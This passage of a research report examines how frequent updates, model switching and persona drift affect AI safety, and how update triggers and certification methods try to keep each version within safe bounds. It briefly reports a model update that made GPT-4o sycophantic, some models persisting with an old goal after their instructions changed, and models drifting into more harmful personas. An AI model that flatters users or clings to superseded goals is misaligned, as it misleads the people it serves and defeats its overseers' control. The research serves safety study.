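|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last report, or the release of a "significantly more capable" model | Every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Each "covered deployment", including incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability | The capability that OpenAI expected |
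| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress; a 2025 revision relies on early-warning tests instead | The last evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Market launch, reason to doubt that the risks are still acceptable, and, with exceptions, every six months for a company's most capable models | The company's earlier justification |
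| SB 53, 2025 | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Whatever the developer's own criteria specify |

A rule that requires a new assessment only after a large enough change can miss a long series of small updates if it compares each version with the one before. Comparing each version with the last one assessed prevents this, because the small changes add up until they reach the threshold. Anthropic formerly had a rule of this kind. The May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared each new model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. It required another once effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or once six months of fine-tuning had accumulated. If each update had added 5% to effective compute, the 29th would have reached the compute threshold.

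Anthropic's current reference point for measuring capability gains can move, because a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model's release, counts as a public analysis. If Anthropic released small updates without system cards, their gains would add up until a separate analysis was due. If every update had a card and was only slightly more capable than the last, the trigger for a separate analysis might never apply. Since the trigger exists to produce a public analysis, this would matter little if every card were thorough, but it would matter if the cards became shorter as releases became more frequent.

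Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule, which limits how long a gradual change can go without a full assessment. Each report covers the models in public use on a particular date, so a version released and withdrawn between two of those dates could be left out of both reports. This gap is minor when models stay in service for months. A company that released versions as often as Cursor does could go through more than 400 in three months, and a similar report would be required to cover only the one in use on the chosen date.

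OpenAI's trigger for incremental updates is partly circular, because someone must notice an unexpected gain before the rule requires a closer look. OpenAI addresses this with automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and with occasional deeper checks on whether those tests still work. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

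OpenAI still used the framework to classify GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (*Path to Astra*), but it has since begun to add checks that are not tied to a release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published later that month, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Checks during training can catch a change that no single release would reveal. But they work best when training comes in distinct runs, and a system like Cursor's, which learns from its users all day, has no obvious point where one run ends and the next begins.

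Under the EU Code, the test is whether the earlier case for accepting a model's risks still holds. Many small changes can together undermine that case even if none does so alone. The rule therefore covers gradual change in principle, provided that the company keeps checking. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model is substantially modified. A developer that compared each version only with its predecessor could treat a long series of small changes as insubstantial. It could not do so if it compared each version with the last one it had reported on.

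Some rules also exempt changes that a developer declared in advance. As Usama and Qadir note, the EU AI Act does not require a new conformity assessment for such changes in a system that continues to learn, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in advance. Both rules depend on updates staying within their declared scope. In the experiments with Qwen and Llama, only about 7–36% of the answers changed by the medical, legal and relabelling updates fell within that scope.

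Most of these triggers depend on dangerous capabilities, but a model's behaviour can change without any new capability. OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An update that makes a model more flattering raises none of these, and neither would a hundred updates that each made it slightly more flattering.

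## Switching between personas, tools and models within an agent

Even at Cursor's pace, versions are hours apart. But an agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps) can change its model, persona or tools within seconds. Coding agents often make hundreds of model calls on a single task, and several let the user switch models partway through by typing a command.

Switched-systems theory describes such an agent more closely than it describes a series of releases. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, write the process down in almost the theory's own form. Let h be the agent's history so far, x the next task, and ψ(h, x) the record of what model ψ does when it gets both. Then

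new h = h followed by x and ψ(h, x)

An agent that switches between models can be described as a switched system, in which the history is the state, the active model is the mode, and the order in which models take over is the switching signal. A log can record all three. Researchers can also copy the history, give it to two models and compare what each does next, which they can't do with a customer's habits. Each mode also stays the same while the system runs, because a model's weights normally don't change during a task.

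One thing the theory needs is still missing, namely a measured distance from acceptable behaviour.

### A dwell time for agents that adapt

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply the theory to AI agents that control a physical system, such as a vehicle. They rank agents by how much of their own decision-making the agents can change while running:

1. The agent follows a fixed rule.
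2. It also adjusts its own parameters and keeps a memory.
3. It also chooses among tools and strategies.
4. It also rearranges its workflow, for example by adding a planner between its sensors and its controls.
5. It also revises its goals and redesigns its own controller.

Their first theorem concerns level 3, where an agent switches modes while its parameters are still changing. It makes three assumptions:

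- The parameters stay within a bounded range. If they were frozen at any value in that range, every mode would have a Lyapunov function that falls at a rate of at least γ.
- The parameters change at a speed of at most ρ, and this change can push the Lyapunov function up at a rate of at most L<sub>θ</sub>ρ times its value. L<sub>θ</sub> therefore measures how sensitive the function is to the parameters, which Eslami and Yu call θ.
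- When one mode's function replaces another's, the value grows by a factor of at most ν.

Here γ and ν are the decay rate λ and the jump factor μ under other names. Adaptation works against the decay, so the function is only certain to fall at a rate of γ − L<sub>θ</sub>ρ. With that rate in place of λ, the earlier derivation gives the required average dwell time:

τ<sub>a</sub> > ln ν / (γ − L<sub>θ</sub>ρ)

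Faster adaptation therefore requires slower switching. Eslami and Yu's simulation uses γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2 and L<sub>θ</sub> = 0.8. With these values, the bound is 1.30 seconds if the parameters do not change and 2.73 seconds if ρ is 0.4. Once ρ reaches 0.76, no dwell time is long enough.

Delay tightens the limit further because an agent that waits for a slow tool before deciding whether to switch is acting on old information about the state. If the total delay never exceeds τ̄, and β measures how much each second of delay weakens the decay, then the bound without adaptation becomes ln ν / (γ − βτ̄). With the simulation's β of 2.5, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the bound from 1.30 to 2.20 seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds to 7.2 seconds.

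A second theorem combines all these effects into one budget. Adaptation, delay, and changes of strategy, workflow and goal all use up part of the same γ, and the theorem guarantees stability only if their total stays below γ. The total could be too large even if each effect passes a separate check. If different agents control different parts of the budget, none of them can verify the total alone.

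An agent also differs from a release schedule because it often decides when to switch based on the current state. Eslami and Yu warn that if an agent always picks the mode that looks best at the moment, it may switch often enough to become unstable. The badly timed gearbox had the same problem because its rule tied the shifts to the peaks of the car's own swings.

### How far the simulation supports the bound

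Eslami and Yu tested the bound on a system with a two-number state and two linear modes, each stable on its own. The test did not involve a language model. Without adaptation or delay, the formula predicts a threshold of 1.30 seconds. They report an observed threshold of about 1.2 seconds in the text and about 1.35 seconds in a figure caption.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the constants do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires γ and ν to belong to the same Lyapunov functions, but Eslami and Yu estimated γ from the slower mode's matrix and left out a term that the simulation adds to both modes. If there is no delay and the system alternates between 1 second in the first mode and 2 seconds in the second, the average hold is 1.5 seconds, which is above the predicted threshold. Yet a calculation with the published matrices shows that a disturbance grows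 by about 50% in every cycle.

They also compare a stable run with an unstable one in which all the mechanisms act at once. In the unstable run, adaptation is faster, holds are shorter and delays are longer. Adaptation alone uses 2.8, which exceeds the budget of 0.609, so the run can't show how much the switching contributed.

Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the assumptions may be difficult to verify for agents built on language models. The formula's vocabulary has nevertheless begun to reach software architects. Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) discusses dwell time and delay in part of an appendix, but reports no measurements of its own.

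### Disturbances within one model

The theorems assume that modes recover when left alone. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) found that whether a language model recovers depends partly on its memory. He fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps, using GPT-4o-mini in most of his 37 experiments. Partway through a run, he inserted 5 to 400 tokens of text, or up to 3,000 in some experiments. He then grouped the resulting text by similarity and checked whether the run had changed groups.

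Adding about 40 tokens of text written to fit the conversation was enough for half the runs to end in a different group from an undisturbed run with the same prompt. But two undisturbed runs also ended in different groups about 35% of the time, because the model picks its words partly at random. Any experiment on language models has to subtract this kind of background variation.

Lasting changes were rarer. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved 36% of runs out of their original group right away and kept them out until the end. In most runs, the inserted text was no longer in memory by the end. When the loop kept its full history, the share of runs that left and stayed out passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. Repeating one passage had less lasting effect than combining different passages of the same total length.

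The results also depended on how the loop updated its history. In loops where each output replaced the previous text, nearly every disturbance seemed to succeed, but mainly because the inserted text became the new state. When the model could read the inserted text for one step but the loop didn't store it, only 12–32% of runs changed groups.

Kaplanski calls a change of group "switching", but the model and the update rule stay the same throughout each loop, so his results concern recovery within one mode. The loops can also settle into several different patterns, and none is obviously the rest point, which is a difficulty for the theory. A run's move to another group may reflect only a change of topic.

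Work on persona drift comes closer to a useful measure of distance. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer) of three open models playing roles from a list of 275. For each model, they subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average for its ordinary assistant persona. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

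The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual persona when discussing coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. This drift occurred within one mode, since the model and its instructions stayed the same.

A reply's position on the axis depended mainly on the latest user message and little on earlier drift. That message explained 53–77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. A model that has drifted may therefore come back when the user returns to an ordinary coding question. Drift could still build up over a conversation, because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply.

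To correct the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. At certain layers, this method raises the activations' component along the axis to a set minimum, but only when it falls below that minimum. The best settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful role, without lowering its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

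A researcher can compute a model's position on the axis at every step, whichever persona is active. This position is not yet a Lyapunov function, which would have to keep falling after a disturbance. It is also an imperfect measure of safety, because models playing a demon gave more harmful replies than models playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant persona.

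### Changing the instructions partway through

A persona usually comes from the system prompt, so changing the prompt is the simplest way to switch personas while keeping the agent's history. The effect on the agent's behavior ranges from an immediate change to none.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that had been talking to its user as "Paul" on the chat service Discord. When a software fault dropped the persona from the system prompt, the agent reverted to its default identity, even though the earlier conversation was still in its context. After an ordinary greeting, it treated Paul as somebody else and denied that it could talk to the user through Discord. Several agent programs have had the same fault when resuming a session.

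*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images by giving them one personality and then, in the same conversation, the opposite one. The second personality took effect, but less strongly than when it was the only one. A model told only to be low in openness scored 1.0 on a standard personality questionnaire, while a model told to be high and then low in openness scored 2.3. The paper attributes the difference to lingering effects of the first personality.

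At the other extreme, an agent's earlier history can completely override its new instructions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models trade simulated stocks for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profit, then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, consistently failed to do so.

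All three studies show a difference between modes, and the last two also show that the old mode still has some influence on the new one through the history. None of them tests switching back and forth, so they could not show whether these effects grow from one cycle to the next.

### One model continuing another's work

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model recovers from another model's mistakes. They told agents to maximise profit while simulated news and messages pressed them to care about emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, but the newer models, working alone, hardly drifted. The newer models then continued from GPT-4o-mini's history for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

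Switching did not cause this instability, because GPT-4o-mini drifted on its own and there was only one switch. But testing each model alone can miss such problems. Qwen and Gemini were steady when they started from a clean history, yet they amplified a disturbance from another model. They would fail the theorem's first assumption, which requires decay from every starting state.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured how performance changes when one model takes over an ordinary conversation from another. They had each of nine models write the last turn of conversations begun by each of the other eight, using 200 conversations from each of two tests. One test consists of questions about a passage of text, and the other adds new formatting and content rules at every turn.

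On the second test, a handover changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points, compared with a model that had written the whole conversation itself. GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when it followed Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 when it followed GPT-5-nano. About a quarter of the 72 pairs showed a statistically significant effect, compared with the one in twenty that chance would produce. On the first test, models sometimes stayed consistent with an earlier answer instead of rereading the passage, even though it was still in view.

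Khraishi and colleagues could explain 70–74% of the variation in these effects with two numbers per model, one for its influence on the model that follows it and one for its sensitivity to the model before it. They recommend replaying old conversations through a new model before it replaces the current one. This would catch a model that handles inherited history badly, which tests that start from an empty history miss. However, it covers only one switch, because the new model writes only the last turn.

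Coding agents allow a longer test of switching. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) used 58,000 runs to compare how a weaker and a stronger model from the same company performed alone and when one replaced the other partway through. The incoming model always kept the edited files, and it also got either the full record of the first model's work, a summary, or no record. The figures below show the percentage of tasks solved. The single-model scores vary with the direction of the switch because each row covers only tasks that were still unfinished at that point.

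| Models and direction | Weaker alone | Stronger alone | Handover with full record | Handover without record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

Every handover scored between the two models working alone. The table therefore shows a difference between modes and the effect of inherited history, but no sign that combining the models was worse than using either the stronger or the weaker one throughout. Removing the record helped the stronger model, apparently because it was no longer misled by its predecessor's mistakes, but deprived the weaker model of useful guidance. Clearing an agent's state at every switch therefore discards useful work as well as mistakes.

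Cost did fall outside the range. For Claude, handing over the full record from the weaker model to the stronger one cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for the stronger model alone, mainly because every later call had to process the long record. Giving up and starting again with the stronger model cost $0.90, including the abandoned work, and solved more tasks.

### Switching back and forth

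Instability could appear with repeated switching, and Choi and colleagues come closest to testing this. They first studied single swaps. When shopping online, the small model Qwen3.5-4B typed 3.8 words per search and the larger Qwen3.5-27B typed 8.2. After inheriting the small model's history, the larger one typed only about 4.5, while the small one typed about 7.9 after inheriting the larger one's. Stronger models generally did worse after inheriting a weaker model's history, even when the two models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks.

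Two models then took turns over four blocks. With the full history, the Qwen pair completed 23.5% of the shopping tasks after the first swap if the small model had started, and 45.6% if the larger one had. The larger model handled two of the three remaining blocks in the first case and only one in the second, so the early history, including the earlier purchases, evidently mattered more than which model did most of the later work. When the larger model received a summary of the small model's work instead of the full record, the two scores rose to 32.3% and 50.3%.

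These results show that the effects of one mode last well into the next, which instability would require, but not that these effects grow. Choi and colleagues used one rate of alternation and ran each condition once. They compared the habits in the alternating runs with those of each model working alone, but did not compare task scores this way.

The single swaps allow a rough estimate of whether alternating between the models would amplify a disturbance. The larger model's search length moved 85% of the way towards the inherited habit, and the small model's moved 94%. If the same shares applied at every swap, a full cycle would keep 0.85 × 0.94, or about 80%, of any disturbance, so the disturbance would fade over repeated cycles.

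But a study that scored each habit separately would miss instability that arises from interactions between habits. If each model shrinks a disturbance in a single quantity, alternating between the models shrinks it too. Switching between modes A and B caused instability because y fed into x in one mode and x fed into y in the other. An agent could contain such a loop if one model responded to untidy notes by making riskier edits, and the other responded to risky edits by keeping untidier notes.

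Routers, programs that choose a model for each step, switch more often. *MTRouter* (2026) compares its router with the earlier Router-R1. After an error on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of tasks in a simulated science laboratory, MTRouter kept the same model about 90% of the time and Router-R1 38%. MTRouter's agents were also more likely to recover on the next turn. Switching less may have helped them, but the two routers were also trained differently and may have chosen different models, which could explain the result instead.

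Some switching helps. *AgentCollab* (2026) describes a small model that got stuck on a hard part of a task, passed control to a larger model until the hard part was over, and then continued on the corrected path. The paper defines a switching ratio as the share of steps run by a different model from the previous step. A ratio of 0.2 means each model runs for about five steps at a time.

The closest evidence of harm from frequent switching comes from a satellite scheduler. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (2026), a language model repeatedly set the weights of a reward that a second program was learning from. One weight jumped between about 0.005 and 0.5. The reward changed nine or ten times during training, compared with five or six when a small neural network set the weights, and each change in effect made the learner start again. But the language model's changes were also larger, and every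 new reward gave the learner a different target, so the result does not separate the effect of how often the reward changed from the effect of how much the rewards differed.

### An experiment that would isolate the switching

None of these experiments isolates instability caused by switching. A test that did would need two models that each recover when run alone, the same tasks run at several switching rates, and enough switches for any growth in instability to appear.

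In the first stage, each model would work alone through a long series of linked tasks. Partway through, the researcher would put a false entry in the agent's notes and compare the run with an otherwise identical run without the false entry. For each model, the difference between the two runs should shrink as the tasks continue, even when the model starts from notes that the other model wrote. If it does not, at least one model is unstable, and any later failure may have a simpler explanation than switching between models.

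In the second stage, the two models would alternate on the same tasks, switching every 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps. Each model would do half the steps at every rate, so a difference between rates could not come from the better model doing more of the work. As a control, two copies of the same model would alternate at the same rates. The researcher would score several habits together, then stop the switching and let one model finish.

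| Cause | What the researcher would see | After the switching stops |
|---|---|---|
| Instability caused by switching | The gap between twins grows from cycle to cycle at some rates, though each model alone shrinks it | The gap fades |
| Small losses that add up | Errors increase with the number of handovers | The errors remain |
| Drift within one mode | One model drifts even when it works alone | The drift continues if that model stays |
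| Difference between models | Average results are about the same at every rate | Results move towards those of the remaining model |

Kaplanski's background rate suggests that a researcher would need about 375 pairs of runs per condition to distinguish a condition in which 45% of twins end up apart from one in which 35% do. Testing each of two models alone, five rates of alternation and five controls would make twelve conditions, or 9,000 runs, less than a sixth of the number that Ganz and colleagues carried out. The runs would also have to be long, because growth can be as slow as it was for modes A and B with four-step holds.

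## Safety properties that hold for every version

Updating less often is one protection against the instability that switching versions can cause. Another is to have every version keep the system within the same set of acceptable states, so that the system stays there however often the version changes.

### What every version would have to preserve

Suppose a shop's AI assistant can pay refunds only through a separate program that refuses any payment taking the day's total above $1,000. The state is the day's total so far, which starts at zero and never passes $1,000, whichever model is active. The shop could therefore change models after every message without weakening the limit. Abbas and colleagues recommend a similar separation for customer support, where an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but may need a separate check to issue it.

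The totals from zero to $1,000 are an invariant safe set that all versions share. A counterpart of a common Lyapunov function would also guarantee recovery. For example, if every version reduced the share of false entries in a user's memory store at a rate of at least 10% a week, whatever the store contained, the share would halve in under seven weeks under any update schedule.

The safety property has to concern the state that the versions share, and each version has to preserve it from every acceptable starting point, including those left by another version. Modes A and B showed that it is not enough for every version to have the same good property when it runs alone.

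A fixed list of tests covers only the starting points on the list and can miss rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from real requests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which is 3,000 failures in a million requests. The refund program doesn't have this problem because it checks every payment.

Properties this easy to enforce don't cover many of the harms that matter. The limit doesn't ensure that refunds go to the right customers or that the assistant gives them honest advice. Recent research tries to certify properties closer to the model's own behaviour.

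### A safe region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, certify a region of a model's weights. Any version inside the region has an acceptable error rate on a chosen task. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a task and a maximum error rate.
2. Draw a box around the current weights by giving each weight a lower and an upper limit.
3. For each test example, calculate the worst output that any weights in the box could produce. Enlarge the box as long as the average worst case stays within the maximum.
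4. After each later update, move any weight that has left the box back to its nearest limit.

For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. With weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 gets a score of 1. If each weight can move by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, so the output for this input is "yes" everywhere in the box. If an update proposed w₁ = 2.7 and w₂ = 0.9, the method would reduce w₁ to 2.4 and accept w₂. In a deep network, the same calculation passes ranges of values from layer to layer and takes at most four times as much computation as running the model once.

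The guarantee holds regardless of the update's training method or data, and a company can switch among versions in the box in any order. This makes the box the closest match among these methods to a shared safe set, although it contains versions rather than states. To protect several tasks, the weights must stay inside several boxes at once. The boxes' overlap always contains the current version, because each new box surrounds a version already inside the earlier ones. But each added task can only shrink the overlap, which leaves less room for later updates.

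The test examples must be a random sample of the task's real inputs, and the result needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 examples, the calculated worst-case error must be about 3.9 percentage points below the allowed maximum to give 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only inputs of the kind sampled, so it does not cover the new inputs that arise when one version's notes change what the next version reads. The method does not apply to a new model with a different number of weights.

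So far the method has worked only at a small scale. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small image networks and on a larger one, where they updated only the final layer after the first task. For language, they trained a single layer on top of the fixed outputs of commercial models to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. The updated models kept a useful level of guaranteed accuracy on the original task, but sometimes did slightly worse on the new one.

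The guarantee can also severely limit how much a model learns from later tasks. When a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, it reached 20% accuracy on the second task with the basic method. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of the upcoming data to decide which weights should stay free to change. In deeper networks, the calculated ranges become looser, which can effectively freeze the early layers. The framework allows for properties such as alignment, but the guaranteed property in all these experiments was accuracy.

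### Declared limits on what an update changes

Usama and Qadir certify where an update changes a model's decisions. Before training, the developer declares a change envelope, the set of requests the update should affect. The developer also publishes a hash of the declaration, a short fingerprint that would expose any later edit. After training, the old and new models answer the same sample of real requests, and an auditor counts how often their decisions differ outside the envelope. The auditor does not need to know the right answers because the test only compares the two models.

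The number of requests needed depends on how much change the auditor will accept. If an update altered 2% of decisions outside its envelope, the chance of seeing no change in n random requests would be 0.98<sup>n</sup>. That chance drops below 5% at 149 requests, so no sound test can use fewer. Usama and Qadir's most efficient test for continuous monitoring needs 172, or more if the update alters some decisions outside the envelope.

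None of the ordinary medical, legal or relabelling updates could meet even a 5% limit. The table compares them with anchored versions, which Usama and Qadir trained with a penalty for departing from the old model's answers to ordinary requests. The intended gain is the rise in accuracy for the medical and legal updates and, for the relabelling update, the rise in the share of science and technology articles filed under business.

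| Model and update | Changed outside envelope, ordinary (%) | Changed outside envelope, anchored (%) | Intended gain, ordinary (points) | Intended gain, anchored (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, relabelling | 21.8 | 1.6 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
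| Llama, relabelling | 30.5 | 2.7 | 83.1 | 83.9 |

These anchored results use a moderate penalty. With the best penalty for each, all six updates met the 5% limit after 200 to 1,750 requests. On a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, all four anchored updates also passed, after 375 to 1,200 requests.

The certificate depends on future requests resembling the sample. If no kind of request becomes more than three times as common, the share of requests with a changed decision outside the envelope can at most triple. But if users start making kinds of requests that the sample did not contain, the certificate does not cover them.

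A low average can also hide a large change in one group of requests. One anchored update, which taught the models a set of altered facts, changed only 5.3% of Qwen's answers outside its envelope and 7.3% of Llama's, but it changed 89–90% of the answers about neighbouring facts that it was supposed to leave alone. Usama and Qadir recommend certifying important groups of requests separately, and they warn against reading "certified" as "safe". The test measures agreement with the old model, so it favours keeping that model's faults as well as its strengths, and even a helpful change outside the envelope counts against an update.

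### No loss for any group

A company may care more about whether any group of users gets worse answers than about whether answers change. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, divide a model's work into slices, such as languages or customer groups, and set the largest acceptable loss for each. The developer uses development data to choose one candidate, freezes it, and then tests it and the incumbent (the version in service) on the same fresh examples. If the results show with enough confidence that every slice is within its limit, the company releases the candidate. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent, and any repaired candidate needs new test data.

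This rule is much stricter than releasing a model because tests detected no harm. Suppose a candidate is really 20 points worse, the limit is 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the looser rule would release the candidate about 56% of the time, because the measurement is too noisy to prove the loss. The stricter rule, which requires evidence that the loss is within the limit, would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

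The difference can grow with the number of slices. In one simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples each, one slice lost 2.2 points, more than the limit of 2. The "no detected harm" rule released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, because avoiding many false alarms across 32 slices requires very strong evidence before any one slice counts as harmed. Zhang and colleagues' rule released it in 2.6%. Their rule needs no adjustment for the number of slices, because it releases a harmful candidate only if the harmed slice passes by chance. But more slices make a good candidate more likely to fail.

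Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on real data by training small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with each digit as a slice and a limit of 3 points. One round of further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the procedure never released a new model. With only 35 to 37 examples per digit, the test's margin of error was about 41 points, so a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit. That was impossible because the incumbent's average accuracy was already 94.8%.

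Even if the two models scored the same, this test would need about 6,700 examples per slice. A test that accounts for how often the models disagree could need far fewer. If they disagreed on 10% of examples, the usual approximation gives about 300 per slice. For 32 slices, that is still almost 10,000 fresh examples for every release.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers one attempted release. For a series of releases, they suggest comparing each one with a fixed reference or limiting the total loss, but they did not test either approach in their experiments.

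### Fixed references and permanent tests

Comparing every version with the same reference version stops small losses from adding up. If no version may score more than 5 points below the reference, the total loss cannot exceed 5 points, even after 144 releases. That many releases could halve the score when each was compared only with the one before it.

Testing against the fixed reference also takes much less data, because the test has to detect a loss of 5 points instead of 0.035. Even if the new version and the reference disagreed on 40% of questions, a 5-point loss would equal two standard errors with 640 questions, compared with about 3.3 million for the smaller loss.

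Usama and Qadir's sequence of four anchored updates shows a similar advantage. Adding up the certified limits for the separate updates allowed up to 12.0% of Qwen's answers and 17.6% of Llama's to change outside all four envelopes. Comparing the final model directly with the original lowered the limits to 5.2% and 6.8%.

A fixed reference does not protect later improvements, as Feng and colleagues found. The company can raise the reference when a version is clearly better, but the highest score so far is a poor choice. If 144 equally good versions are each scored with an independent standard error of one point, the highest score will typically be about 2.6 points too high. Requiring every later version to match it would block most versions that are just as good. Retesting the highest-scoring version and using the new score as the reference largely removes this problem.

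An old reference version provides no baseline for abilities it lacked. If it could only read email, the company can't use it to judge whether a new version sends email safely. For that, the company needs an absolute standard, such as sending email only to people the user has approved.

A permanent regression set is a collection of past failures that every new version must avoid repeating. It catches old faults that return, but it becomes less informative when developers tune their models to pass it or test many candidates against it. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful, at least one passed an ordinary test in 97.5% of trials. Making the test strict enough to account for 100 attempts cut that rate to 3.0%.

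The same problem arises when a company reuses test data from one release to the next. Usama and Qadir show that if the company picks one of four candidates at each release, the permitted chance of error must be divided by 4 at the first release, 16 at the second, and more than a million at the tenth. The number of requests needed grows only with the logarithm of that divisor. For an update that changes nothing outside its envelope, each further release adds about 27 requests at a 5% limit. The correction covers only the choice among candidates, so it no longer applies if developers study the test questions and train on similar ones.

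A company can avoid this problem by writing new tests after it freezes the model and using them for only one decision. New tests can also cover new products and new kinds of misuse. But they will still miss a harm that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's checks on GPT-4o missed sycophancy.

### What rollback leaves behind

Zhang and colleagues' procedure rejects a bad candidate before it affects any user. Rollback puts an earlier version back into service after the newer version has changed the state.

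For example, suppose a disturbance starts at (0, 1) in mode A. If A keeps running, neither number ever exceeds 2. If the system instead switches to B after one step and rolls back to A after one more, A resumes at (1, 4.25), and its next step takes x to 9. The rollback restores mode A exactly, and A eventually brings the system to rest, but only after a swing more than four times as large as it would have been without the switch.

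Rolling back a deployed AI model restores the old weights, and perhaps the old prompt and tools, but it leaves the newer version's memory entries and edited files in place. Customers who rewrote their prompts for the newer version now use them with the older one. Any security flaw that the update fixed may also return.

A company can also restore a saved copy of the memory, but then users lose everything useful that the newer version recorded. If each entry is labeled with the version that wrote it, the company can review only the suspect entries. The review has to happen quickly, because the restored version may copy a false entry into a new one labeled with its own name. Qi and colleagues list versioned logs and rollback mechanisms among the basic components of an agent, but they also warn that agents with tools can take irreversible actions, and a log cannot recall an email that has been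 sent.

Before a release, a company can test a rollback by running the old version with a copy of the memory and files that the new version produced in trials. Testing the old version with its original memory would not show whether it can read the new version's notes.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a scheme that approves a range of future changes to a medical device before they happen. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how it applies to devices that use AI. The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, and FDA's 2025 edition keeps the same three-part plan:

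- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the performance it should achieve and how often updates will occur. It also states whether software will make the change automatically.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

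The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make any listed change that passes the protocol, without submitting a new application. For example, the plan for a device that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided that the device still detects at least 92% of strokes. Every version released under the plan would have to meet the same minimum, so repeated updates could not gradually lower it.

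The law also prevents unreviewed changes from becoming the baseline for the next device. Manufacturers can bring many new devices to market by showing they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under the plan. A modified version can serve as the baseline only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

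The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Each change must maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness and keep the device within its intended use, so a plan could not allow the stroke detector to start diagnosing tumours. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court order. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves automatically, but it regards them as more complex and suggests setting firm boundaries for the updates.

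This kind of plan suits a device that has one use and gives answers doctors can later check. A general-purpose assistant has thousands of uses, and many of them have no accepted measure of harm to use in place of the 92%.

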